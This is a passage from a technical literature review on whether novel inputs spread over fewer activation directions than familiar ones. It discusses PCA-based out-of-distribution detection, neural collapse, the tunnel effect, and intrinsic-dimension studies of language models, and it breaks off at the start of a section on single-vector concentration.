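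They also tried fitting PCA to the training activations of only the class the network predicts, instead of all classes together. This improved the reconstruction error in all 32 comparisons for convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 for vision transformers. A novel activation can lie inside the subspace all the classes span together but outside the subspace of any one class. For example, it may combine a direction in which cats vary with one in which trucks vary.

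### Differences between networks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on networks trained on four image collections. In transformers pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned, scores based on the residual or the reconstruction error were among the best at every degree of novelty. In a 13-layer convolutional network trained from scratch, those based on class scores or on the geometry of the classes did better.

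The convolutional network was much closer to neural collapse than the transformers. On a scale where 0 means that the class averages line up exactly with the final weights, it scored between 0.03 and 0.13, compared with 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers. Low-rank weights limit the outputs for every input to a few directions, so novel activations may also end up in the training subspace. This might make residual scores less effective in a collapsed network, even though its training data leave the most directions empty. The explanation is uncertain, because the two kinds of network also differ in architecture and pretraining.

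Pretraining may be the more important difference. Seleznova and colleagues found that detectors that look for regular structure in the training data, including their own, tended to do best in pretrained networks. The training objective matters too. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* also tested an ImageNet network trained to place images of the same class close together. With this network, CoP's average rose from 0.839 to 0.922, about twice as much as the energy score's.

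### Why a large residual does not mean fewer directions

A large reconstruction error shows that an input differs from the data used to fit PCA, which need not be the network's training data. Ndiour and colleagues (2022) took a network trained on ImageNet and fitted PCA to its activations for photographs of industrial products without defects. Neither these photographs nor those of defective products came from the network's training data. A randomly chosen defective product had a larger reconstruction error than a randomly chosen intact one with a probability of 0.984, averaged across 15 categories.

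PCA favours the set it is fitted to because it finds the directions that capture the most variance in that set. Suppose one set has variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 along four directions, and another has 1, 2, 3 and 4 along the same directions. The first set's two leading components capture 70% of its own variance but only 30% of the other's. Fitting PCA to the second set instead reverses the figures. The same could happen in an untrained network, so low overlap is evidence of a training effect only if it is lower than in an untrained control.

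A large residual also leaves the spread of the novel set unknown. Suppose the training activations have zero mean and vary almost entirely along the first four of eight principal components, in equal amounts, so their participation ratio is about 4. In two novel sets, every activation has a coordinate of +1 or −1 along each of the eight training components, with both signs equally common. Each input in set A has the same sign on all eight components, while the signs in set B are independent. Both sets have half their variance outside the first four components, but the participation ratio is 1 for set A and 8 for set B.

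| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of every input | 2 | 2 |
| Overlap with the training subspace | 50% | 50% |
| Variance along each training component | 12.5% of the total | 12.5% of the total |
| Share of variance along the set's own first component | 100% | 12.5% |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 8 |

A detector based on reconstruction error would give every input in both sets the same score, and the curves of explained variance along the training components would be identical and flat. But set A varies along a single direction, fewer than the training data, so the curve along its own components is as steep as possible. Set B varies along twice as many directions as the training data. Researchers can tell the two sets apart only by measuring how the novel activations vary together, for example by fitting PCA to those activations alone.

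## Whether collections of novel images spread over fewer directions

The most literal way to test the question is to fit PCA to the novel activations alone and check whether a set of novel images varies over fewer directions than a comparable set of familiar ones. According to the main theoretical argument, novel images should vary over more directions near a classifier's output, because training compresses the familiar images there. However, some experiments suggest that the same layers compress novel images too, and few studies measure the spread of both sets in one network.

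### Neural collapse

If a classifier keeps training after it labels almost all its training images correctly, its last hidden layer tends towards neural collapse, in which the representations of each class shrink towards their average, and the averages become equally spaced and line up with the final weights. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, add that the network then in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

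The averages of *K* classes then span *K* − 1 directions. If the classes are equally common, their averages, measured from the overall average, add up to zero, so the others determine the last one. Three class averages, for example, form an equilateral triangle, which lies in a plane. Because the averages are equally spaced, the variance is the same along each of the *K* − 1 directions, so the participation ratio is also *K* − 1. A fully collapsed network with ten classes therefore has a participation ratio of 9, even if the layer has 512 coordinates.

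Training does not pull novel images towards these averages. If novel images keep differences that training has removed from the familiar classes, they may vary over more than nine directions. Ndiour and colleagues found large reconstruction errors for novel images near the output of a CIFAR-10 network. This is consistent with novel images varying over more directions, but reconstruction errors do not measure spread, as explained earlier.

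### When the prediction fails

The argument applies only near the output. In a classifier's early layers, the features are ones that many kinds of images share, and training does not gather the representations of each class at a single point.

It also requires few classes relative to the layer's width. With 1,000 classes, the collapsed arrangement needs 999 directions, but a layer with 512 coordinates has at most 512. Familiar images could then fill the whole space, leaving novel images no room to spread further.

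Collapse must also be nearly complete. Suppose the differences between ten classes produce a variance of 1 along each of nine directions. If variation within the classes adds a variance of 0.01 along each of the 512 directions, the participation ratio is 21.6 instead of 9. If it adds 0.1, the ratio is 228. Training-like images that were not in the training set may cluster less tightly than the training images themselves, so their participation ratio may be well above 9 even in a network that has collapsed on its training data.

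Novel images can spread over more directions only if the network's weights pass those directions on. They could also spread over few directions because they land close to only a few of the class averages. If they were divided equally among three of the ten, they would form a triangle with a participation ratio of 2. The CIFAR-10 network that sorted MNIST digits into about three classes might behave like this, although an image can receive a class label without landing near that class's average.

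In the extreme case, all the novel images land near one point. *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* found something similar in autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. When this compressed code was large enough, an autoencoder trained on MNIST digits reconstructed images of random pixels as similar character-like shapes, whichever of ten distributions the pixels came from. The shape differed between autoencoders.

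Novel activations can cluster tightly around one point and still have a high participation ratio. If they vary with a standard deviation of only 0.01 in each of 100 directions, the ratio is 100. But if the activations for one image in every hundred are also shifted by a distance of 1, always in the same direction, the ratio falls to 3.9. A low ratio can therefore be due to a few unusual images.

### The tunnel effect

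Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, measured how image classifiers compress activations from layer to layer. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each layer's activations while keeping the network fixed. In VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the probe on layer 7 reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. In ResNet-34, which has 34 layers and connections that skip some of them, probes did not reach that level until layer 20. They call the remaining layers the tunnel because these layers add little accuracy but compress the activations.

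Spread is measured by numerical rank, the number of components whose variance is more than a thousandth of the largest. In VGG-19 and in simpler, fully connected networks, the rank fell across the tunnel's layers to about the number of classes. It stayed higher in ResNet-34. In the deeper layers of VGG-19, the rank fell close to the number of classes within the first 75 training steps, so this compression does not require the long training that produces neural collapse.

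Numerical rank can make the compression look more abrupt than it is. In the 512-coordinate example, lowering the within-class variance per direction from 0.002 to 0.0005 reduces the numerical rank from 512 to 9, but the participation ratio falls only from 11.1 to 9.5.

To test novel images, Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained the probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most of these experiments, the probes classified the new images most accurately at the last layer before the tunnel. Accuracy then fell through the tunnel, closely following the drop in numerical rank.

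Probe accuracy does not reliably indicate spread. Suppose images from two novel classes vary equally along ten directions, and only the first direction separates the classes. A layer that removes this direction reduces the probe to chance, but the images still vary along nine directions. If the layer instead removes the other nine, the images vary along only one direction and the probe's accuracy does not change.

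Another experiment is better evidence that the tunnel limits the spread of unfamiliar images. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the network after each stage. When they joined the early layers from the first stage to the tunnel from the second, accuracy on the first five classes was 92.5%, compared with 92.0% with the original tunnel. But when the second task had fewer classes than the first, its tunnel performed poorly on the first task. They conclude that the tunnel compresses activations according to the number of classes it was trained on, whichever classes those are. If so, it would also confine novel images to few directions. The evidence is limited because the second tunnel developed from the first, so the earlier classes were not entirely new to it.

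### Networks without a tunnel

The tunnel is much weaker in networks trained on more varied images. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes). They fitted 8,604 probes and tested each network on eight novel data sets, comparing probe accuracy at the last hidden layer with the best accuracy at any layer. On novel images, 39 networks retained on average less than 80% of their best accuracy, and only four retained 95% or more. All the networks trained on CIFAR images had a tunnel.

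The number of classes had one of the largest effects. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, increasing the number of classes from 10 to 100 greatly reduced the tunnel. Adding images per class made much less difference. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share of accuracy retained from 64% to 78%. Higher image resolution also helped. In an 11-layer network trained on ImageNet-100, the tunnel disappeared when the images were 224 pixels wide instead of 32. Increasing the depth of one architecture from 11 to 17 layers lowered the average share of accuracy retained from 89% to 69%.

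Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used networks that other researchers had trained on the full ImageNet data set. Only the two versions of ResNet-50 had a tunnel, and it was weak in both. When Harun and colleagues repeated the tunnel-exchange experiment on ImageNet-100, accuracy on the first 50 classes fell from 74% to 54%, so the later layers of that network were specific to the classes they had learned.

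These results limit how far a finding about spread in CIFAR networks generalizes. If a network compresses its representations only a little near the output, neural collapse gives little reason to expect familiar images to spread over fewer directions than novel ones. Training on less varied images can lead to stronger compression. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes a particularly severe loss of rank in networks trained on images from a single domain.

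### Fewer directions than neural collapse predicts

A network can also compress familiar images into fewer than *K* − 1 directions. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, call this the rank-deficit bias and trace it to softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. If the scores are *e*₁, *e*₂, …, the probability of class *i* is

exp(*e*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*e*ⱼ / *T*).

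The temperature *T* controls how even the probabilities are. At a high temperature, the network needs large differences between scores to make a confident prediction. Masarczyk and colleagues found that the network produces these differences by aligning the strongest directions of each layer's activations with the strongest directions of the weights. The signal along these few directions multiplies from layer to layer and becomes much larger than the signal along the others. An architecture that starts with small scores has the same effect as a high temperature.

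Few directions are enough because softmax can turn scores that vary along only two directions into confident predictions for any number of classes. For example, ten classes could lie at equal angles around a circle, with each class's score equal to 30 times the cosine of the angle between the image and the class. An image at the same angle as its class then gets a probability above 99% for that class.

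Masarczyk and colleagues compared ordinary networks with versions whose class scores started small. The table shows the numerical rank of the class scores and the drop in probe accuracy on novel images from the best layer to the last, as a share of the best accuracy.

| Training data and network | Rank, ordinary | Rank, small initial scores | Accuracy lost, ordinary | Accuracy lost, small initial scores |
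|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 9 | 9 | 10% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 99 | 72 | 16% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 73 | 45 | 58% | 53% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 99 | 27 | 5% | 50% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ResNet-50 | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |

Three of the ordinary networks have exactly the rank that neural collapse predicts. Lower rank usually goes with a larger loss of accuracy on novel images, but rank can't fully explain this. The CIFAR-10 network lost more than three times as much accuracy with no change in rank, and VGG-19 lost slightly less accuracy when its rank fell.

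The ranks are also of little use for comparing novel images with familiar ones. Each network has one rank, not a separate rank for each set of images. Class scores also cannot vary over more directions than there are classes, whatever the input, so novel images could vary over hundreds of directions in the last hidden layer without this appearing in the scores.

The compressed networks were better at detecting novel images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, the probability that a detector correctly ranked a random pair of one familiar and one novel image rose from 0.62 to 0.76 in ResNet-34. The average activation of novel images was also closer to perpendicular to the familiar class averages. This is evidence that novel and familiar activations overlapped less, but the average doesn't show how many directions the novel activations spread over.

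### Reducing collapse on purpose

Harun and colleagues (2025) tried to control collapse directly. They divided a network into an encoder followed by a projector. During training, a penalty pushed each encoder activation away from its nearest neighbour, which works against collapse and tended to raise the rank of the encoder's activations. The projector had fixed weights chosen to encourage collapse.

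In a 17-layer network trained on ImageNet-100, probes on the encoder misclassified 42% of images from new classes, averaged over eight data sets, compared with 66% for probes on the projector. But the projector was better for detecting novel images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, a detector wrongly accepted 65% of novel images when it used the projector and 88% when it used the encoder.

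This suggests that activations with more variety among familiar images also preserve more of the differences between new classes. But the encoder and the projector differ in depth and design as well as in collapse. The penalty alone also didn't account for the improvement over an ordinary network. The ordinary version of the 17-layer network misclassified 50% of images from new classes, and the new design misclassified 42%. When the new design kept batch normalisation, the usual way of rescaling activations, it misclassified 52%. The new design barely changed the error for a small vision transformer.

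### Predicting failure on new classes

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the arrangement of familiar images predicts how well a network will represent new classes. The researchers trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay, random start and optimisation method. All the networks classified more than 99% of the training images and 88–95% of the test images correctly. They then froze each network and trained a probe on its last hidden layer to recognise classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

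Chou and colleagues measured the spread of each familiar class separately, so differences between class averages could not dominate the result. Their measures included the participation ratio and the effective dimension, which gives more weight to the images that matter most for separating classes with a linear classifier. Networks with a lower value on either measure tended to perform worse on the new classes. On the study's conference poster, the correlations between effective dimension and probe accuracy are 0.68 to 0.95 for the five kinds of network. For the network's accuracy on familiar images, the correlations are 0.12 to 0.76.

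They then used the geometric measures to compare two sets of weights for each of the published ImageNet networks. The newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy. For 14 architectures, the measures clearly favoured one set, usually the older one. On nine other image collections, the favoured set did better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while the set with higher ImageNet accuracy did better in only 37%. The measures did worst for the two largest vision transformers. The favoured set did better on one of the nine collections for one transformer and on four for the other.

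These correlations make it less plausible that training compresses only familiar images and leaves the variety of novel images intact, as one version of the collapse argument holds. If it did, there would be little reason to expect a network with tighter familiar classes to perform worse on new classes. It seems more likely that novel images lose useful directions too. However, Chou and colleagues measured only the spread of familiar images, and a probe can lose accuracy even if the number of directions stays the same.

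The pattern did not extend to corrupted versions of familiar images, for which accuracy on clean images was the best predictor. Untrained networks have very high spread within classes but represent new classes poorly, so more directions are a good sign only among networks that have already learned to classify.

### Direct comparisons

Few published studies appear to compare the participation ratio, effective rank or explained-variance curves of familiar and novel images in the same trained network, with components computed separately for each set. The closest results use other measures or leave part of the comparison unclear.

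In an appendix, Uematsu and colleagues report a lower stable rank for CIFAR-100 images than for CIFAR-10 images in the deeper layers. This suggests that collections of novel images spread over fewer directions, but it is weak evidence for the reasons given earlier.

*The Tunnel Effect* might provide a second example. In its experiment with new classes, numerical rank and probe accuracy both fell across the tunnel, but the main text doesn't specify which images were used to compute the rank. Chou and colleagues describe it as the rank of the novel images. If they are right, the novel images spread over fewer directions in later layers than in earlier ones.

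Even so, the novel images would not necessarily end up narrower than the familiar ones. Suppose both sets have a participation ratio of 100 before the tunnel, and that it falls to 9 for the familiar images and 30 for the novel ones by the end. The tunnel has removed most of the directions in both sets, but the novel set is more than three times as wide as the familiar one. If the novel set's ratio had fallen to 4 instead, that set would be less than half as wide as the familiar one. Both outcomes are consistent with the drop in probe accuracy.

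*Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares how the last hidden layer's activations for training, test and novel images form connected groups and loops. These features do not determine how many directions the activations spread over. For example, ten separate groups can lie along one line or spread over nine directions.

A direct comparison would also have to use the same number of classes for novel and training-like images. Chou and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Galanti and colleagues that neural collapse can extend to new classes if a network was trained on enough classes with many images each. In such a network, 100 new classes could vary over 99 directions, while ten new classes could vary over nine.

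## Whether unfamiliar text spreads over fewer directions in language models

A language model produces one activation per token at each layer, so researchers have to choose which activations to collect. They can take the last token's activation from each of many prompts, which shows how much prompts differ from one another, or the activations of all the tokens in a single prompt, which shows how much the parts of one text differ. This choice can reverse the result. Shuffling the words of ordinary text lowers the estimated dimension across prompts but raises it within a prompt.

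Most of these studies measure intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points rather than counting principal components. The two methods can disagree about shuffled text as well.

### Shuffled text across many prompts

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary and shuffled text in five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. Every model had 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. The text came from BookCorpus (novels), WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources including books, code and social media.

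Cheng and colleagues took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each corpus and kept only the last token's activation, because no other token can carry information about the whole sequence. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) also uses only the last token. For the shuffled version, Cheng and colleagues randomly ordered all the tokens in a corpus before cutting them into sequences.

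Their estimator, GRIDE, works like TwoNN but can use more distant neighbours. It compares each point's distances to its 2*k*-th and *k*-th nearest neighbours, for a *k* the researcher chooses. The estimates for ordinary text were in the tens and peaked in the middle layers, while those for shuffled text stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia the peak grew during training, so the gap between ordinary and shuffled text probably reflects something the models learned.

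Cheng and colleagues chose *k* by eye, separately for ordinary and shuffled text, which weakens the comparison. The two values differed in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and corpus, sometimes by a factor of four. These differences probably didn't create the result. On BookCorpus, OPT-6.7B and Pythia had the same *k* for both kinds of text, and ordinary text still had the higher peak. Doubling or halving *k* also made little difference to the estimates for ordinary text.

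BookCorpus had lower dimension estimates than the other two corpora in all five models. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because the corpus consists of novels in lower-case letters and is the least similar to the training data. If so, less familiar natural text would have a lower dimension across prompts. But a corpus of novels may also be less varied than the Pile, and at least three of the models had books in their training data.

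### Why the linear count points the other way

*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* measured the linear and nonlinear dimension of the same activations. Its test sentences follow a fixed 17-word pattern, with 50 possible words in each category, such as jobs, colours or animals. The researchers shuffled the words within each sentence and took the last token's activation for 10,000 sentences at a time. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

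Shuffling lowered the TwoNN estimate, in line with Cheng and colleagues' results, but raised the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. The TwoNN estimates were in the tens, while the component counts were on the order of a thousand. Shuffled text uses more directions by the component count, which is the better test because principal components are directions, whereas TwoNN estimates the number of local coordinates.

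A simplified example shows how a few choices can produce many directions. Suppose a sentence has three positions, each filled from its own list of 50 words, and the activation is the sum of three vectors, one for each word in its position. If all these vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the activations vary along 49 directions for each position, so three choices produce 147 directions in total. Shuffling the words within each sentence lets any of the 150 words appear in any position. This gives 450 combinations of word and position, and the activations then vary along 445 directions.

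This explains how shuffling could raise the linear count, but not why it lowers the nonlinear one. The researchers propose that linear dimension reflects the superficial variety of the text, while nonlinear dimension reflects its meaning. They measured superficial variety by compressing each data set with the program gzip. The compressed size had a rank correlation of at least 0.86 with the linear count in seven of the nine models, but no significant correlation with the TwoNN estimate.

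The two effects also appear at different points in training. The link between compressed size and linear count was present from the start, so the larger linear count for shuffled text is probably not learned. The nonlinear effect appeared after about 1,000 training steps, roughly when the models began to improve on language tasks.

The 99% threshold gives a lot of weight to small variances. Shuffled text could therefore need more components to reach it and still have a lower participation ratio, as in the earlier example of two spectra.

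### Shuffled text within one prompt

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of each prompt from the representations of all its tokens. They used 2,244 texts from the Pile and cut each to 1,024 tokens so that differences in sample size would not affect the comparison. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. For the main results, they used the GRIDE estimator with the distances from each token to its second and fourth nearest neighbours.

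They varied the amount of shuffling by dividing a prompt into blocks of 256, 64, 16, 4 or 1 tokens and putting the blocks in random order. In Llama, the estimate peaked in the early to middle layers, and smaller blocks gave a higher peak. Completely shuffled prompts also had a higher peak on average across all 2,244 texts. Two other estimators gave the same result.

Another test kept the word order of WikiText passages but replaced some words with random, unrelated ones. Replacing 10% of the words was enough to raise the estimate in Llama. The estimate kept rising with more replacements and typically levelled off when 40–60% of the words were replaced.

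Viswanathan and colleagues also tested whether the choice of texts alone explained why their result differed from that of Cheng and colleagues. They took a 20-token passage from each of the same 2,244 texts, shuffled it, and compared the last tokens across passages in Llama. This time, ordinary text had a higher peak than shuffled text, so the reversal remains when the model and the source of the texts are the same.

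Viswanathan and colleagues give conflicting explanations for the reversal. They argue in the main text that the dimension rises because the last tokens of different prompts share little meaning, but in an appendix they argue that it falls for shuffled prompts because their last tokens share even less.

Alternatively, a model may use context to make the tokens of one text more alike and different texts more distinct, and shuffling may disrupt both processes. Two findings offer some indirect support. Schulte and Rügamer report that the average cosine similarity between the last tokens of different prompts stayed at about 0.2 through Llama's layers, where 1 means that two activations point in the same direction. Viswanathan and colleagues found that the similarity between tokens of the same prompt increased. Neither comparison tests whether shuffling changes these similarities.

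### Fine-tuning on one kind of text

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller data set, allows a more direct test of familiarity. *Less is More* (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model that predicts hidden words in a text, on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues. The study then compared the original and fine-tuned models on new MultiWOZ dialogues, Wikipedia articles and Reddit comments.

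The dimension estimate for each data set uses 60,000 token activations from the last layer, pooled from up to 7,000 texts. It is the average of the results from applying TwoNN separately to each token's 128 nearest neighbours. It therefore describes small regions of activation space, which can contain tokens from many texts.

Fine-tuning lowered this local dimension by 1.19 standard deviations on the new MultiWOZ dialogues, but changed it by only 0.08 on Reddit and 0.10 on Wikipedia. Each comparison uses the same data set before and after fine-tuning, so differences in genre or vocabulary between data sets can't by themselves explain the drop.

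Fine-tuning therefore raised the local dimension of the other text relative to that of the familiar dialogues. This fits the argument that training compresses only the inputs it includes, and is evidence against a general tendency for unfamiliar text to become narrower. But it does not show that the unfamiliar text had a higher dimension than the dialogues. Wikipedia was also in RoBERTa's original training data, so it was unfamiliar only relative to the fine-tuning data. The Reddit comments are a better example of novel text because they date from 2022, after RoBERTa's release.

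Local dimension also fell in small models that learned to generalize. The researchers trained each model on a different share of all possible additions modulo 197. Every model soon learned its training examples almost perfectly, but only those trained on more than 20% of the sums learned to solve the rest. In these models, the local dimension of the training examples dropped as accuracy on new sums began to rise. The researchers estimated local dimension only for training examples, so the results do not show whether new sums had a higher or lower dimension than training sums.

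### Difficulty, genre and rare words

Unfamiliar text is often hard to predict, but so is some familiar text. Viswanathan and colleagues compared the dimension of unshuffled prompts with their average surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. Prompts with higher surprisal tended to have a higher dimension, with rank correlations of about 0.7 in OPT. Pythia, which was trained on the Pile itself, showed the same tendency, so the relation holds even among texts of a kind the model was trained on.

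They explain this with a simplified model of the last layer. Suppose that a model's predictions are spread uniformly over all the ways of dividing probability among *D* words. The average entropy of the predictions is then

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*D*,

which is roughly ln *D* − 0.42 for large *D*. It is 1.93 for 10 words and 3.28 for 40, so predictions that can vary in more ways are also more uncertain on average. Real predictions are not uniform in this sense, and the explanation doesn't cover every layer. Around layer 20 of Llama, prompts with a higher dimension tended to have less uncertain predictions when the researchers decoded them from that layer.

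Across prompts, the relation with difficulty is less clear. In 15 combinations of model and corpus, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.46 between surprisal and the highest dimension in any layer, which chance could plausibly explain (*p* = 0.09). The correlation also partly reflects differences between models.

Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, found almost no relation between dimension and prediction loss within texts after controlling for length. Length can't explain the relation that Viswanathan and colleagues found, because all their prompts had the same number of tokens. The studies used different estimators and texts, and the code in the Pile may partly explain why their results differ.

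Pedashenko and colleagues estimated the dimension of 172,750 texts by tracking how a text's tokens join into connected groups as the permitted distance between neighbours grows. With the model Gemma-2-2B, they obtained the following averages:

| Kind of text | Mean dimension within a text |
|---|---|
| Scientific and technical | 7.5–8 |
| News and encyclopedic | 8–9 |
| Essays, opinions and fiction | 9–10.5 |

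The genres ranked in nearly the same order with two other models. The estimate was higher for texts with more varied vocabulary and lower for texts with more repetition between sentences.

These differences could easily be mistaken for an effect of novelty. A researcher who used short stories as unfamiliar text and scientific abstracts as familiar text would find a higher dimension for the stories, even if the model's training data included plenty of both. Fiction has a high dimension when measured within a text, but the novels in BookCorpus had a low one when measured across prompts. Shuffled text shows the same reversal between the two measurements, although differences in estimator or capitalisation might explain that one.

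Genre could also affect how well these estimates detect malicious prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a classifier on the dimension at each layer of Llama, and it separated malicious from harmless prompts with 90–94% accuracy on three data sets. In one set, all the malicious prompts came from a collection of attacks and the harmless ones from the Pile. The classifier could have learned to recognise the source or style of a prompt, so its accuracy is not evidence about novelty.

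Repetition may also explain part of the word-replacement result, because replacing words at random removes some of a text's repetition. Pedashenko and colleagues report that their estimates changed little when they destroyed a text's meaning but preserved its pattern of repetition. Faulty machine-generated text had a very low dimension if it was repetitive and a very high one if it was disconnected. Unusual features of a text can therefore raise or lower the estimate. Their main analysis excluded estimates below 2 or above 18, so it provides little evidence about such faulty text.

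They also suggest that their texts have a linear dimension of about 60, compared with a local dimension of about 10. They base this on the finding that the variance explained by the first *k* principal components correlates most strongly with the intrinsic-dimension estimate when *k* is about 60. That correlation does not show that a text varies along 60 directions.

Rare words raise a similar problem. Pedashenko and colleagues credit *Less is More* with showing that common tokens lie in regions of low local dimension and that rare or specialised terms need more dimensions. But rarity is not the same as unfamiliarity, because a rare medical term can occur in the training data and a common word can appear in an unfamiliar kind of text. Sampling may also contribute to the difference in dimension. If a word occurs only three times in a sample, at least 126 of its 128 nearest neighbours must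 be other words, whereas the neighbours of a word that occurs 1,000 times may all be occurrences of that same word.

### What estimates of intrinsic dimension measure

Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true intrinsic dimension in language models is zero at every layer for any text, so it cannot explain any of these differences.

The proof starts from the model's finite vocabulary, which allows only finitely many prompts of each length. One could therefore list every possible prompt from shortest to longest. Each prompt produces one last-token activation at a given layer, so one could list the possible activations too. The set of possible activations is therefore countable, and every countable set has dimension zero.

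This follows from the formula for dimension at a point, which divides the logarithm of the probability within a distance *r* of the point by the logarithm of *r*. Suppose one activation has a probability of one in a million. The probability within *r* of it is then at least one in a million, however small *r* is, so the logarithm of that probability is at least −13.8. But the logarithm of *r* falls without limit. At *r* = 10⁻⁶⁰ it is −138, so the ratio is at most 0.1 and approaches zero as *r* shrinks further.

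Schulte and Rügamer note that this argument depends on tokens, so it does not apply to image models. The estimates still have meaning despite the argument, because they describe how points are arranged at the distances present in the sample, which are never arbitrarily small. For example, the points of a grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns also have dimension zero, but in a random sample of 1,000 of them, the nearest neighbours are typically about 16 grid steps apart and the sample looks two-dimensional. Because these distances depend on the number of activations and the choice of neighbours, both must be the same when comparing familiar and novel text.

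To find out what determines the dimension estimates, Schulte and Rügamer examined the last tokens of 10,000 WikiText prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. This brings the ratio between them closer to 1, which raises the estimated dimension. For example, if a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 1 and 1.5, the TwoNN formula gives a dimension of 2.5. If both distances increase by 2, it gives 6.5.

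The entropy of the spectrum rose and fell across the layers much as the estimates did, so Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is distributed over linear directions. If they are right, the lower estimates for shuffled text across prompts would be evidence of lower spread after all.

However, *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* found that shuffling moved the TwoNN estimate and the 99% linear count in opposite directions. These findings may not conflict, because entropy gives less weight to very small variances than the linear count does. Two measures can also follow the same pattern across layers but rank two kinds of text differently at one layer. Measuring the entropy effective rank of the same ordinary and shuffled sentences would show whether it follows the TwoNN estimate or the linear count.

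### Which results concern novelty

The fine-tuning experiment gives the most direct evidence about novelty, because it changed what the model had learned while the texts stayed the same. It suggests that unfamiliar text takes up relatively more dimensions, but it tested only one small model and used a local measure.

Shuffled text is an extreme kind of novel input, closer to random noise than to photographs of a new class of object. Shuffling also makes text harder to predict, so experiments with shuffled text can't separate the effects of unfamiliarity from those of difficulty. The findings on surprisal, genre and rare words do not test novelty, since each of those properties varies among texts in a model's training data.

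None of these studies compares the number of principal components for natural text known to be novel with the number for matched familiar text. Pythia would suit such a test because its training data are public. Researchers could compare articles written after the data were collected with older articles of the same genre, length and average surprisal, and repeat the measurement in an untrained copy of the model.

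## Whether one novel input has a more concentrated activation

Studies of image classifiers and language models have reported that a single unfamiliar input has a more concentrated activation than a familiar one. These studies measure concentration over singular values or coordinates, not over the features the network uses.

### The largest singular value of one image

Song, Sebe and Wang (2022), in *RankFeat*, took the values that a convolutional layer produces for one image and arranged them in a matrix *X* with one row per channel and one column per position. Such a matrix is a sum of terms

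*s* *u* *v*ᵀ,

where *u* is a pattern across channels, *v* describes how strongly that pattern appears at each position, and the singular value *s* is the size of the term. If every position had the same activation, one term would be enough.

In a 101-layer ImageNet network, the largest singular value tended to be much larger for photographs of scenes than for ImageNet images, while the next few were similar for both. This makes the matrix more concentrated for scenes. For example, if the singular values change from 10, 4 and 3 to 15, 4 and 3, the largest value's share of the sum of squares rises from 80% to 90%.

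Song and colleagues then subtracted the leading term and passed the remainder through the rest of the network. The predicted class changed for most novel images but stayed the same for most familiar ones. A detector that applies the energy score after this subtraction correctly ranked a novel image against a familiar one with an average probability of 0.922, compared with 0.867 for the best earlier method.

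The larger singular value could arise without a loss of features. The values in *X* are not centred, and none are negative after ReLU, so the leading singular value mostly reflects the average activation over positions. It grows if the image looks similar everywhere, as many textures do, or if the activation vectors are longer, as they tend to be for natural novel photographs in ImageNet models.

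Song, Wang and Sebe (2023), in *RankFeat&RankWeight*, found a similar effect when they removed the leading term of a weight matrix instead. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) cautions that removing this term entirely may discard information needed to classify familiar images, and adjusts the term's strength through training.

The original detector has done badly on other networks. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that in a 50-layer ImageNet network it scored 0.51 on novel images close to the training classes and 0.54 on more distant ones, where 0.5 is chance. In a smaller network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, it scored 0.38 on the distant images. In *RankOOD* (2025), its error rate on close novel images was about 81%, compared with 55% for a detector that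 uses only the classifier's top probability. These results make it unlikely that predictions for novel images depend on the leading term in general, though they don't show that the singular values behave differently in those networks.

### Measuring the concentration of one vector

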